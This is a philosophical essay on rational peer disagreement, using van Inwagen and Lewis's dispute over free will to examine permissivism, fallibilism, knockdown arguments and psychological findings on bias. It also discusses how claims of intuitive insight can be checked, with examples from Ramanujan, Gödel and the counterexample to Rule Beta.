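One alternative to special insight is *permissivism*, the view that one body of evidence can make more than one opinion on a question rational. Philosophers call its denial uniqueness. Gideon Rosen gave a well-known statement of permissivism in "Nominalism, Naturalism, Epistemic Relativism" (2001), where he observes that jurors can disagree about a hard case, and paleontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. A moderate permissivist holds only that the same evidence can make different levels of confidence rational, so 50 percent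 and 70 percent might both be rational. Van Inwagen would need the strong version, on which the same evidence can make it rational for one person to believe a claim and for another to deny it.

Strong permissivism would answer the argument from shared evidence that troubled him in 2010. A strong permissivist can accept that the evidence directed neither man to his view but deny that this makes either view irrational, because evidence may allow a belief without requiring it. The two men could then disagree without either having missed anything.

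Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) is the standard attack on this view. According to Ballantyne's summary in *Knockdown Arguments* (2013), White's main argument concerns someone who believes a claim while granting that his evidence makes it just as rational to deny it. He can't say that he believes the claim because the evidence favors it, and without that reason he might as well have flipped a coin. White also imagines a pill that gives a person one of two opposite beliefs at random. If both beliefs would be rational on the evidence, it is hard to see why anyone should bother thinking when he could take the pill, a complaint much like the one Clifford's ghost made about van Inwagen.

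Permissivists usually reply that people bring different standards to the evidence. Perhaps van Inwagen gives great weight to what seems obvious about ability, whereas Lewis cares more about how well a view fits with the rest of his philosophy. Each man reaches one conclusion by his own standards, and taking a pill that might give him the other conclusion would be a bad substitute for thinking. This seems to me a good answer to the charge that each belief is arbitrary from the believer's own point of view. But van Inwagen still has to explain why he should keep using his standards once he grants that Lewis's are just as rational. If the two sets of standards lead to the truth equally often, then on a question where they disagree, each man has even odds of being right. So a permissivist can agree that both men were rational before they compared notes and still think both should become less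 confident afterwards.

Permissivism is attractive partly because it lets each side respect the other. Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that it can't do this in many philosophical disputes. The dispute over free will is plausibly one of them. Van Inwagen finds it incredible that an ordinary person is able to do something that would have required a prior miracle. Someone who finds a claim incredible will not easily agree that, given the evidence, accepting it is as rational as rejecting it.

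### Two forms of fallibilism

Van Inwagen might hope that something weaker than permissivism is enough to explain the disagreement. Everyone who isn't a skeptic accepts that good evidence sometimes leads to a false conclusion, so perhaps Lewis had good evidence and was unlucky. But in *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence*, Bögner, Meyer and colleagues (2018) distinguish Weak from Full-blown Fallibilism and argue that van Inwagen can't accept the first while rejecting the second, although he seems to want to.

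On a natural reading, the weak claim is that a person can have sufficient evidence for something false, and the full-blown claim is that two people can have sufficient evidence, even the same evidence, for opposite conclusions. In general, someone can accept the first without the second. Ballantyne mentions the nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the luminiferous ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. They had excellent evidence for the ether, and physicists today have excellent evidence that it does not exist. The evidence changed, so nobody has to conclude that one body of evidence supports both views.

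Suppose, as van Inwagen would like to say, that Lewis was rational in accepting compatibilism, and that a rational belief requires sufficient evidence. Then Lewis had sufficient evidence for compatibilism. If van Inwagen has the same evidence, and it is also sufficient for incompatibilism, then the same evidence is sufficient for both views. He can avoid this conclusion by denying that they had the same evidence, which is the appeal to insight again, or by denying that one of them was rational. He could also drop the requirement of sufficient evidence. As Bögner and colleagues note, he calls Clifford's moral rule about evidence unattractive, but he never explains in much detail what makes evidence sufficient or how sufficiency is related to truth.

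Their chapter also suggests a reason not to be alarmed by the full-blown claim. Scientists often have data that fit two theories equally well, and they don't give up on finding the truth, because further data may decide between them. Their situation would be much worse if no possible data could. Similarly, rational disagreement on sufficient evidence may be harmless as long as it is temporary. This is reassuring about many scientific disputes, but van Inwagen published the Consequence Argument in 1975, and nobody can say what new evidence would bring the two sides together.

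### Arguments that compel no one

Lewis had his own view of why disputes like this one don't end. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he warns readers not to expect knockdown arguments for his theories. "Philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively", he writes, though he allows that Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier may have done it. (Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of a certain kind can settle every question of arithmetic, and Gettier found cases of justified true belief that aren't knowledge.) According to Lewis, a theory survives its refutation at what he calls a price, and philosophers measure that price by arguing.

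Van Inwagen agrees that philosophy has no knockdown arguments for substantive theses, and he once applied a very demanding standard to an argument outside philosophy. Ballantyne retells his story about Church's Thesis, a claim about which mathematical functions can be computed by a mechanical procedure. Van Inwagen had thought the case for it would convert any rational person. Then he learned that László Kalmár, an important authority, doubted the argument and was inclined to think the thesis false. Van Inwagen was unwilling to suppose that Kalmár was mad or irrational, so this one dissenter led him to withdraw the example.

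Ballantyne calls an argument knockdown if and only if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that she did, would be *strongly* irrational to reject its conclusion. He includes "strongly" because even a feeble argument can make it slightly irrational to reject its conclusion for no reason at all. He includes the condition about doubt because someone can understand an argument perfectly and still reasonably doubt that she does, for example if she wrongly believes, on good evidence, that she has just swallowed peyote. He also considers defining a knockdown argument as one that persuades all the experts, but rejects this because a whole field can be biased and an expert can fail to hear of a good argument.

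This definition gives van Inwagen an option he doesn't seem to have considered. If the Consequence Argument isn't knockdown, then Lewis did nothing strongly irrational in rejecting it, but he may still have responded to it imperfectly. The balance of reasons could slightly favor incompatibilism, in which case Lewis made a small mistake of the kind excellent philosophers make all the time. Van Inwagen refused to call Lewis irrational, and that word is certainly too strong for such a small mistake. On this account, van Inwagen needs neither permissivism nor an insight, but he does need to explain why he should think the mistake was Lewis's.

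Daly (2016), in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, considers one way of arguing that Lewis was wrong. If Lewis had been both brilliant and right, he should have been able to explain the flaw in the argument clearly enough for lesser philosophers to see it. Many of them read and understood his explanation but were not convinced, which is some reason to think he was wrong. The same reasoning applies to van Inwagen, who was also brilliant and spent years trying to show Lewis that free will and determinism can't both be real. If anything, both men's failure suggests that Lewis was right about philosophical argument, and that being able and correct is often not enough to persuade an able opponent.

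### Where the weights come from

If philosophers are working out the unwelcome consequences of each view, van Inwagen and Lewis may agree about nearly all of them. Lewis's compatibilist has to say that if he had raised his hand, a law of nature would have been broken. Van Inwagen has to say that a woman with no desire to press a button was unable to press it. He also has to believe in free actions that nothing determines, and he admitted in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000) that he could not explain how such actions are possible. Each man can understand all these consequences and still find the other's, taken together, too hard to accept. This account describes the deadlock better than any other in this section, since it predicts that both sides would get clearer about the consequences without changing their views, as they did. But it doesn't explain why the same consequence seemed far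 harder to accept to one of them than to the other.

Richard Colledge takes up this question in *Rethinking Disagreement*, drawing on European philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. He is interested in disputes he calls incommensurable, in which discussion stops because the two people interpret the world differently, not because either has misunderstood a particular point. His best illustration comes from Étienne Gilson, a Catholic philosopher who had tried to convince other Catholic philosophers of an error in metaphysics. One man asks the other whether he sees it, tells him to look more closely, and asks again, but the other still doesn't see it. Gilson says that the first man can then only try to explain why the other doesn't.

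Colledge explains such failures by looking at what people bring to an argument. A person can use logic to work out what follows from his premises, but he needs some reason to care about the premises, and Colledge borrows Simon Blackburn's idea that a consideration has weight with us only because we already care about something. What we care about depends on temperament, childhood, native language, politics, religion and much else. Colledge then suggests that van Inwagen's "incommunicable element" might be the entire context in which a philosopher thinks, or even the philosopher himself, rather than a mysterious piece of evidence. Following Gadamer, he does not consider this context simply a source of error, because a person without any prior attitudes could not understand anything.

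This explains well why van Inwagen could not hand over what he had, since nobody can hand over a whole life. It is less convincing as an explanation of this particular dispute. Van Inwagen and Lewis were American philosophers of almost the same age who wrote in the same style, read the same journals and admired each other's work. The most obvious difference in their outlooks is that van Inwagen is a Christian and Lewis was an atheist, but that does not explain van Inwagen's view, because he took incompatibilism for granted in 1965, long before his conversion. Some other difference may have been responsible, but Colledge gives no way of finding out which. Nor does a context justify a belief merely by producing it, since a man's upbringing can prevent him from seeing something true as well as equip him to see it.

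### Suspending judgment, and defending a view without believing it

Feldman's answer for van Inwagen and Lewis is that neither was justified in keeping his belief once each knew what the other thought and why. He doesn't offer this as an explanation of how they came to disagree, and it is compatible with almost any explanation. Its advantage is that if van Inwagen had no justification, we don't need to look for one, and his failure to identify one is no longer puzzling.

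Daly has two objections to suspending judgment about every disputed question. A philosopher who becomes an agnostic because able people disagree with him still disagrees with able people, since van Inwagen and Lewis both thought that one should take a side. Daly also thinks the agnostic gives other people's opinions too much weight. When Zeno argued that nothing moves, the Greeks had no duty to disbelieve their own eyes just because Zeno was the better philosopher. The first objection isn't very strong. Someone who is 50 percent confident of incompatibilism is closer to both men than either is to the other, and whether one should take a side is a different question from whether determinism rules out free will. The second objection works for motion, but only because people have excellent independent evidence that things move, and van Inwagen's intuition about free will has no comparable support.

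A more practical worry is that if everyone suspended judgment about disputed questions, philosophy would stop, and no one would write books like *An Essay on Free Will*. Two recent proposals are meant to let philosophers keep writing such books without believing the views they defend.

Helen Beebee's "Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy" (2018) starts from the fact that philosophers disagree too much for their methods to yield knowledge of which substantive theories are true. She concludes that they should aim instead at what Lewis saw as their common task, finding out which stable combinations of theory and opinion can withstand examination. A philosopher can contribute by working within a view that she accepts for that purpose without believing it. Lewis, however, thought each of us would settle on one of the stable positions, and he believed his own theories.

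Zach Barnett, in "Philosophy Without Belief" (2019), is more concerned with sincerity. A lawyer can defend a client she thinks guilty, but most people don't want philosophers to defend views in that way. Barnett suggests that a philosopher should defend what seems right to her when she sets aside other people's disagreement. She may not believe the view once she takes that disagreement into account, but she can still defend it sincerely because her own thinking about the arguments leads her to it.

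Barnett compares philosophers to a team whose members vote on the answer to a logic problem. Suppose the team has five members, each gets 70 percent of such problems right, and their errors are independent. If each votes for the answer his own reasoning supports, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If the other four defer to whoever votes first, the team will be right only 70 percent of the time. So a member who privately thinks the answer his reasoning supports is probably wrong should still vote for it, because the team does better when each vote adds new information.

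Van Inwagen could have followed Barnett's proposal and acted the same in public, writing the same books, defending the same premises and reporting that Lewis's weak thesis strikes him as incredible. The proposal could even explain why philosophers who are privately unsure disagree in public for so long, but it doesn't describe van Inwagen, who was not privately unsure. It also fits less naturally with his views on religion and politics, which people have to live by and vote on. A philosopher who follows Barnett still has to explain why the arguments seem different to her and to her opponent when both set the disagreement aside.

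### Personality and judgments about free will

Psychologists have looked for such an explanation in people's personalities. In "Do Judgments about Freedom and Responsibility Depend on Who You Are?" (2009), Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely measured the personalities of people without special training and asked them to judge whether someone who does wrong in a deterministic world acted freely and was responsible. People who scored higher on extraversion were more likely to give compatibilist answers. Feltz and Cokely suggested that such differences might partly explain why some philosophical disputes never end.

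Philosophers often reply to findings like this that training removes the influence of irrelevant factors. Eric Schulz, Cokely and Feltz tested this claim in "Persistent Bias in Expert Judgments about Free Will and Moral Responsibility" (2011). They measured how much people knew about the free will debate and found that extraversion was still associated with compatibilist judgments among those who scored as experts. In 2019 Feltz and Cokely combined the results of ten years of research in a meta-analysis and again found the association, though it was modest.

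A modest association leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, and people divided evenly on both measures, about 60 percent of the more extraverted half would give compatibilist answers, compared with about 40 percent of the less extraverted half. Nobody could reliably guess a person's view of free will from how extraverted he is. And nobody has shown that Lewis was more extraverted than van Inwagen.

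The studies also measure something rather different from what divided the two men. Someone who reads a short story about a wrongdoer and calls him responsible may be reacting to the wrong he did, or may not understand what determinism implies. As in the PhilPapers Survey, some of those who count as compatibilists may be compatibilists only about responsibility. A person can also score well on a test about the debate without having worked through the Consequence Argument as Lewis did. The 2011 study is therefore good evidence that temperament can still influence people who know about the debate, but much weaker evidence about specialists who have spent decades on one argument. Nobody can assign people a personality at random, so some third factor might also produce both the trait and the judgments.

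### The quirk seen from outside

Even so, the studies raise an awkward possibility for van Inwagen, who had imagined a neural quirk that lets him see an entailment other philosophers miss. A psychologist with no opinion about free will would describe such a quirk as a feature of some people's brains that makes incompatibilism seem evident. An introverted temperament could fit the same description. The psychologist could learn everything about how the feature works and still not know whether it helps people see the truth or merely inclines them to an opinion.

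Introversion is still a poor candidate for the quirk. Van Inwagen was trying to describe a rare accident that favored him on one question, whereas introversion is common and affects how people respond to many things. If it let people see the truth about free will, many philosophers should have seen it. Extraverts could also claim the advantage, perhaps because sociable people better understand what we are doing when we hold one another responsible. The studies don't favor either claim, but they do reduce the need for the quirk, because a known, ordinary trait may already account for some of the difference that van Inwagen proposed an unknown accident to explain.

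### When a belief's cause should weaken it

Van Inwagen worried about such causes before the personality studies appeared. In a passage from "Freedom to Break the Laws" (2004) that Daly quotes, he says that his philosophical opinions may depend on his genes, very likely depend on what his parents taught him, and certainly depend on where he went to graduate school. He says they even depend on whom he happened to meet at conference receptions. He took this as a very strong reason to become a skeptic about nearly all philosophical questions.

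Daly replies that the argument proves too much. If I had grown up in North Korea or in an Amish community, I would have had different beliefs about science and history as well as philosophy, but I don't give up my belief in evolution because of that. I would have had different evidence, which doesn't show that the evidence I have is bad. This is right about beliefs that came from different evidence, but it helps van Inwagen less, because by this stage he thinks that he and Lewis had the same evidence. If the turn at the reception led him to a good argument, Lewis could hear it too. If it only left him with a preference for one sort of answer, he has more reason to worry.

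In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White considers criticisms such as "You only believe that because your parents did." He argues that discovering what caused a belief seldom undermines it by itself. The discovery matters when it gives a person reason to think that his way of forming the belief is unreliable. Often, though, it only reminds him that people with other backgrounds disagree. He then faces the ordinary problem of disagreement, to which the story about his parents adds very little.

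A cause can weaken a belief without destroying it, as some invented figures show. Suppose again that a thesis strikes 70 percent of able people as evident if true and 30 percent if false, so that one person's report favors it by 7 to 3. Now suppose we learn that this person is an introvert, and that among introverts the figures are 75 percent and 45 percent. The odds fall to 5 to 3, and our confidence falls from 70 percent to about 63. If introverts found the thesis evident equally often whether it was true or false, the report would be no evidence for it. So van Inwagen should ask how strongly the truth of such theses affects whether people with his temperament find them evident, which a correlation between extraversion and compatibilism doesn't show.

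Robin Hanson reached a stricter result in "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes" (2006). A prior, in a Bayesian model, is the probability a person gives a claim before he considers the evidence. Kelly had pointed out that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different priors, and van Inwagen could say that he and Lewis did. Hanson asks what such people should think about where their priors came from. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, one giving people a prior of 70 percent for incompatibilism and the other 30 percent, and chance decides which version a child inherits. Van Inwagen learns that he has the first version and his sister has the second. Which version he inherited had nothing to do with whether free will is compatible with determinism, so he has no reason to prefer his 70 percent to his sister's 30.

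Hanson shows that someone who keeps an unusual prior while thinking consistently about its origin must believe that the origin was special. He must think that his prior would have been different only if the probabilities themselves had been different, and that other people's priors vary for reasons unconnected with the truth. Two people who agree closely enough about how they got their priors can't consistently keep different ones. Van Inwagen's remarks about genes, parents and conferences suggest that he and Lewis would have agreed about how they got theirs. Neither would have claimed that his own upbringing depended on the truth about free will while the other's was a matter of chance.

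Hanson's condition is hard to apply to incompatibilism, because if the thesis is true, it is presumably a necessary truth, and there are no circumstances in which its probability would have been different. Van Inwagen can't say that he would have been born with another temperament if compatibilism had been true. He could instead say that whatever makes incompatibilism seem evident to him has also made other theses seem evident, and that those have usually turned out to be true.

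## How a claim of insight can be checked

To find out whether what seems evident to him is usually true, van Inwagen would have to compare it with answers he did not supply. He can try this even if he can't convey the insight. Other people can see what he predicts, what he later explains, and whether anyone else comes to agree. Similarly, a patient can count how often a doctor's diagnoses are right without understanding how she makes them.

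### Four checks

Some nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) how researchers went through particular cases with the nurses and identified a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers then created a program to teach the signs to new nurses.

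The blood tests provide the most direct check, a record of similar judgments that other evidence later confirmed. Such a record can show that a person is reliable even if nobody learns how she does it, and a good record soon becomes hard to explain by luck. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions has about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. But the record has to include her mistakes, and the questions have to resemble the one in dispute.

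A person may also later manage to state her grounds, as the nurses did with help, and others can then judge them. This check is easy to abuse, because people often invent reasons for judgments that had other causes, and Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to expect accurate explanations from decision makers. A stated ground supports the original judgment only if it holds up when other people test it.

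If other people can acquire the insight through training, the person who has it is probably responding to something others can detect. But what they detect may have no connection with the truth. An astrologer, for example, can train students to read horoscopes exactly as he does. With the nurses, one can also check the trainees' judgments against the blood tests.

Lastly, other people may arrive at the same view. If they haven't influenced one another and mistakes on the subject tend to go in different directions, their agreement is hard to explain unless they are responding to the same facts. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they had the same teachers, or if everyone is prone to the same mistake on the subject. Anyone who uses this check must also count the people who arrived at the opposite view.

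An insight that van Inwagen has not yet found words for could pass all of these checks. If no words could ever convey it, he will never be able to state its grounds, but he might still have a good record and be able to train people by example, the way children learn to recognize dogs.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure after each assessment that he knew how the candidate would do, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Even after seeing these figures, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

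The two psychologists nevertheless agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something about the situation calls up a pattern that the expert has stored in memory. It follows that skilled intuition has two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen.
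- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those signs, which requires practice and good feedback.

A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have as much experience, but if public information reliably predicted a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions of this general kind.

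The feeling of being right can't replace these conditions. Kahneman and Klein write that "there is no subjective marker" that distinguishes correct intuitions from those produced by unreliable shortcuts. They add that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together, rather than on its quality. A philosopher who has spent decades making his opinions consistent with one another therefore has reason to distrust his confidence in them.

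Their account also leaves little room for van Inwagen's neural quirk. They say that without an opportunity to learn, a valid intuition can only be a lucky accident. Van Inwagen did describe the quirk as a lucky accident, so they needn't deny that he could have one. But the exceptionally gifted people they describe don't seem to have incommunicable insights. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters couldn't find for themselves, but the others could see that the idea was sound once someone led them through it. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", yet everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Lewis, by contrast, went through van Inwagen's argument as carefully as anyone and was not convinced.

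Van Inwagen could reply that seeing what follows from what, unlike recognizing a sick baby, doesn't depend on experience. This is right for very simple steps, but compelling errors occur in pure reasoning too. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at top American universities give that answer, as do about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. First impressions can be as wrong in arithmetic as anywhere else, but here anybody can check them by adding up the prices.

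### Ramanujan's theorems

Mathematicians have this advantage on a much larger scale. They are on the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions with genuine expertise, which Kahneman and Klein cite. The most famous case of mathematical insight without proof is Srinivasa Ramanujan. In January 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras with little formal training in advanced mathematics, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy several pages of theorems with almost no proofs. He credited his formulas to a family goddess, which gave Hardy no reason to accept them. Hardy recognized some results, proved others with difficulty, and thought the strangest must be true because nobody had the imagination to invent them.

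Ramanujan's notebooks contain more than three thousand results, also mostly without proofs. The mathematician Bruce Berndt worked through them for over twenty years, supplying proofs or finding them in the literature, and published his work in five volumes between 1985 and 1998. Nearly all the results turned out to be correct. Many were theorems that European mathematicians had already proved, which disappointed Ramanujan's admirers. These rediscoveries are still excellent evidence of insight, because he had reached them largely on his own.

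Two of Ramanujan's formulas, the Rogers–Ramanujan identities, passed nearly every check. Each equates an infinite sum with an infinite product. Ramanujan found them in India but could not prove them, and neither could Hardy or the colleagues Hardy asked. In 1917 Ramanujan came across an 1894 paper in an old journal in which L. J. Rogers had proved both. Issai Schur, working in Germany during the war, found them independently at about the same time. Ramanujan then produced his own proof, so he eventually stated adequate grounds for something he had believed for years.

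Ramanujan did much worse with prime numbers. In the 1913 letter he claimed to have an expression for how many primes lie below any given number, "the error being negligible". His expression was equivalent to one Bernhard Riemann had found in 1859. It is very accurate for numbers a person can check. There are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and the formula overshoots by only 97. But a theorem that Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood published in 1914 implies that the error eventually exceeds any limit. Hardy later explained that Ramanujan had reasoned roughly as if the zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, had no complex zeros. It has infinitely many, and they cause the irregularities he missed.

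His calculations had given him feedback, but only from numbers too small to reveal the problem. A mathematician who knew only his general record would have trusted the claim about primes almost completely. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven expertise fractionated, and give the example of an auditor who is skilled with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. They think fractionated expertise is typical of professionals, so a record supports a new judgment only if the new question calls on the same skill.

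### Gödel and the size of the continuum

One of van Inwagen's own examples of a conviction without proof is more difficult. It concerns Kurt Gödel and the continuum, the collection of all points on a line. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor had shown that infinite collections come in different sizes, and that there are more points on a line than whole numbers. He conjectured that no size lies between these two, which is known as the continuum hypothesis. The infinite sizes in increasing order are written ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The whole numbers have size ℵ₀, so the hypothesis is that the continuum has size ℵ₁.

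If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot refute the hypothesis, as Gödel proved in the late 1930s, or establish it, as Paul Cohen proved in 1963. Gödel still expected new axioms to settle the question, and he came to think that the hypothesis was false. He held that we have something like a perception of sets, since "the axioms force themselves upon us as being true".

Gödel treated this as something he could communicate. In "What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?" (1947) he listed consequences of the continuum hypothesis that he found highly implausible, such as the existence of sets that contain as many points as the whole line but are extremely sparse in certain respects. Other experts could understand these consequences, but many didn't share his reaction. The set theorist Donald Martin wrote in 1976 that some of his colleagues found it hard to see why they were implausible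 at all.

Gödel tried again in a 1970 manuscript, where he proposed axioms about how fast sequences of numbers can grow and argued from them that the continuum has size ℵ₂. Other set theorists found that the proof failed. In a second manuscript he argued from a related axiom that the continuum hypothesis was true. He published neither manuscript. In an unsent letter to the logician Alfred Tarski, he explained that he had written the first while recovering from an illness and taking drugs that affected his mind. He did state grounds for his conviction, but they did not support it as he had hoped.

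Mathematicians still disagree about the size of the continuum. Hugh Woodin, who has done as much as anyone on the problem since Cohen, argued around 2000 for axioms that make it ℵ₂, but later favored a program that would make Cantor's hypothesis true. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that one of the main proposed axioms implies another, which strengthened the case for ℵ₂ because both give that answer. Some set theorists think there are many equally legitimate universes of sets and no single answer. Gödel may have been right about ℵ₂, but his colleagues have not accepted that figure on his authority, even though few people have had a better record in logic. Set theorists get quick and decisive feedback about what follows from the axioms, but very little about which new axioms are true.

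### The counterexample to Beta

The free will dispute contains both kinds of question. Whether the Consequence Argument is valid is a matter of logic, and van Inwagen was wrong about it in 1983. Rule Beta leads from Np and N(p ⊃ q) to Nq, where N marks a truth that nobody has a choice about. In "A Reconsideration of an Argument against Compatibilism" (1996), Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta together lead to another rule, that if no one has a choice about either of two truths, then no one has a choice about their conjunction:

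1. □(p ⊃ (q ⊃ (p & q))). This is a truth of logic.
2. N(p ⊃ (q ⊃ (p & q))). From line 1, by Alpha.
3. Np. An assumption.
4. N(q ⊃ (p & q)). From lines 2 and 3, by Beta.
5. Nq. An assumption.
6. N(p & q). From lines 4 and 5, by Beta.

Then they described a coin that nobody tossed, although somebody could have. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it would land neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. So the assumptions are true and the conclusion is false. Since Alpha is hard to fault, Beta must be invalid.

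Van Inwagen conceded the error in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000) and repaired the argument by changing what it means to have no choice about something. He still found compatibilism very implausible. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, quotes a simple version of the repair from 2013. In this version, a true statement is untouchable if nobody, past or present, has been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the statement *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample under this definition. If the woman had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so it is not an untouchable truth that it didn't.

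The new rule also depended on van Inwagen's intuition, and Hausmann remarks that there seemed little reason to trust his intuition after the first one had failed. Van Inwagen wrote in 2017 that he accepted the revised rule but thought it rather less likely to be valid than he had once thought the original. In 1983 he had thought the prospects of proving Beta were bleak, because he knew of no accepted rule from which it followed.

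Hausmann then proves the revised rule that if p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then q would also still be true whatever anyone did. The formal proof needs only standard rules for "all" and a small part of the logic of "if it had been the case that", which Lewis, van Inwagen's main opponent, had worked out in 1973. So van Inwagen's second intuition about validity was correct.

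These two results are a very short record, but they show how a record can change an estimate of someone's reliability. The earlier estimate that van Inwagen's apparent insights are right 80 percent of the time treated 90 and 70 percent as equally likely. After one error, 70 percent is three times as likely as 90, and the estimate falls to 75 percent. One success then raises it to 76. These changes are too small to settle anything, and the figures apply to free will only if people who are good at recognizing valid rules also tend to be good at recognizing true premises.

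Beta works in ordinary examples, such as the sun swelling up and the oceans boiling away, but fails in cases that involve chance, which he had not considered. Like Ramanujan with the primes, he had tested the idea only on cases that could not expose its fault. Once McKay and Johnson described the coin, he saw the problem and admitted it. So a paragraph can be enough to show an able philosopher what he is missing about validity, which makes it less likely that Lewis was missing something of that kind for twenty years.

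The repair does not settle whether the premises about the past and the laws are true, and Hausmann leaves that question open. Lewis held that J was able to raise his hand, and that if he had, a law would have been false. On that view the laws are not untouchable, so Lewis could accept the revised rule and still reject the conclusion. Oddly, the technical definition also implies that anyone who does something he is able to do counts as able to falsify every falsehood, including the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. Hausmann quotes Benjamin Schnieder's complaint that the argument owes much of its appeal to premises stated in ordinary terms. It may be obvious that nobody can change the laws of nature, but it is much less obvious that they are untouchable in the new sense.

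Van Inwagen remained confident in incompatibilism after Beta failed. One would expect this if he could see directly that incompatibilism was true, but also if he were merely attached to the conclusion.

### Philosophers and the order of examples

One might at least expect an insight into the truth of a premise not to change for irrelevant reasons. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this for moral judgments in "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012). They surveyed more than three hundred people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 academics from other fields and nearly 1,400 people outside academia online. Participants judged pairs of similar cases, presented in random order. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle, in one case by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one man and in the other by pushing a man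 into its path. Other pairs concerned the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and whether a person deserves more blame when a careless act happens to turn out badly.

People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted at the end of the questionnaire, including the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Some of them had apparently used their training to find a principle that fitted the judgments they had just made.

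Extra time for reflection didn't reduce the effect of the order in which cases were presented in "Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection" (2015). Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also used a problem that describes the same outcomes of a public health program either as lives saved or as deaths, and the wording influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other academics. Neither effect was smaller among people who said that they had already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

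Such results limit how reliable the judgments can be, though perhaps less than one might think. Suppose that 60 percent of philosophers accept a principle after seeing the cases in one order and 45 percent after seeing them in the other. Then at least 15 percent would answer differently depending on the order, and each of them is wrong in one of the two orders. The order effect alone therefore guarantees an average error rate of only 7.5 percent, and it doesn't show how many of the other judgments are right.

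The experiments weaken a general defense of philosophical insight, that philosophers' long training makes their reactions to cases trustworthy. The results also fit with the modest link between extraversion and compatibilism that psychologists found even among people who knew the free will debate. But the experiments don't apply directly to van Inwagen. He has held the same view since 1965, so the order in which he reads examples evidently doesn't change it, and Lewis's view was stable too.

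### Checks that the free will dispute allows

In the free will dispute, a philosopher can build a proper track record only on questions of logic. She could write down how sure she is that various rules and entailments hold before anyone has proved or refuted them. Van Inwagen suggested in 2010 that he might see an entailment his opponents miss, and this record would test that ability. If he instead sees that a premise about what people are able to do is true, the record would be of little use, because nobody has an independent list of correct answers to check such premises against.

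Van Inwagen has already convinced one opponent that an entailment holds. "When Is the Will Free?" (1989) argues that anyone who accepts the principles behind incompatibilism should also accept that people seldom act freely, since a person who sees decisive reasons for one course is not able to take another. Several philosophers disputed this. But van Inwagen recalls that Daniel Dennett, a well-known compatibilist, agreed that the argument was unanswerable and thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning a proof that it has an absurd consequence. The two agreed about the entailment but drew opposite conclusions from it about incompatibilism.

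His efforts to state his grounds have produced a valid argument, but Lewis's followers still reject its premises. Gödel was in much the same position in 1947, when he could derive consequences from the continuum hypothesis but could not convince others that they were implausible.

The training check gives van Inwagen some encouragement. Incompatibilists were scarce in the 1960s. In the early 1990s, he remarked at a conference that compatibilism was the standard view, and Michael Slote replied from the audience that incompatibilism had become at least the majority view. Van Inwagen likes to think his book deserves a good share of the credit. If so, he has conveyed whatever he sees to many people, and it is incommunicable only to people like Lewis. But philosophers who already find incompatibilism attractive may be more likely to specialize in free will, and readers can be persuaded of false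 theories too. There is no independent check, like the blood test, on whether the people he persuaded are right.

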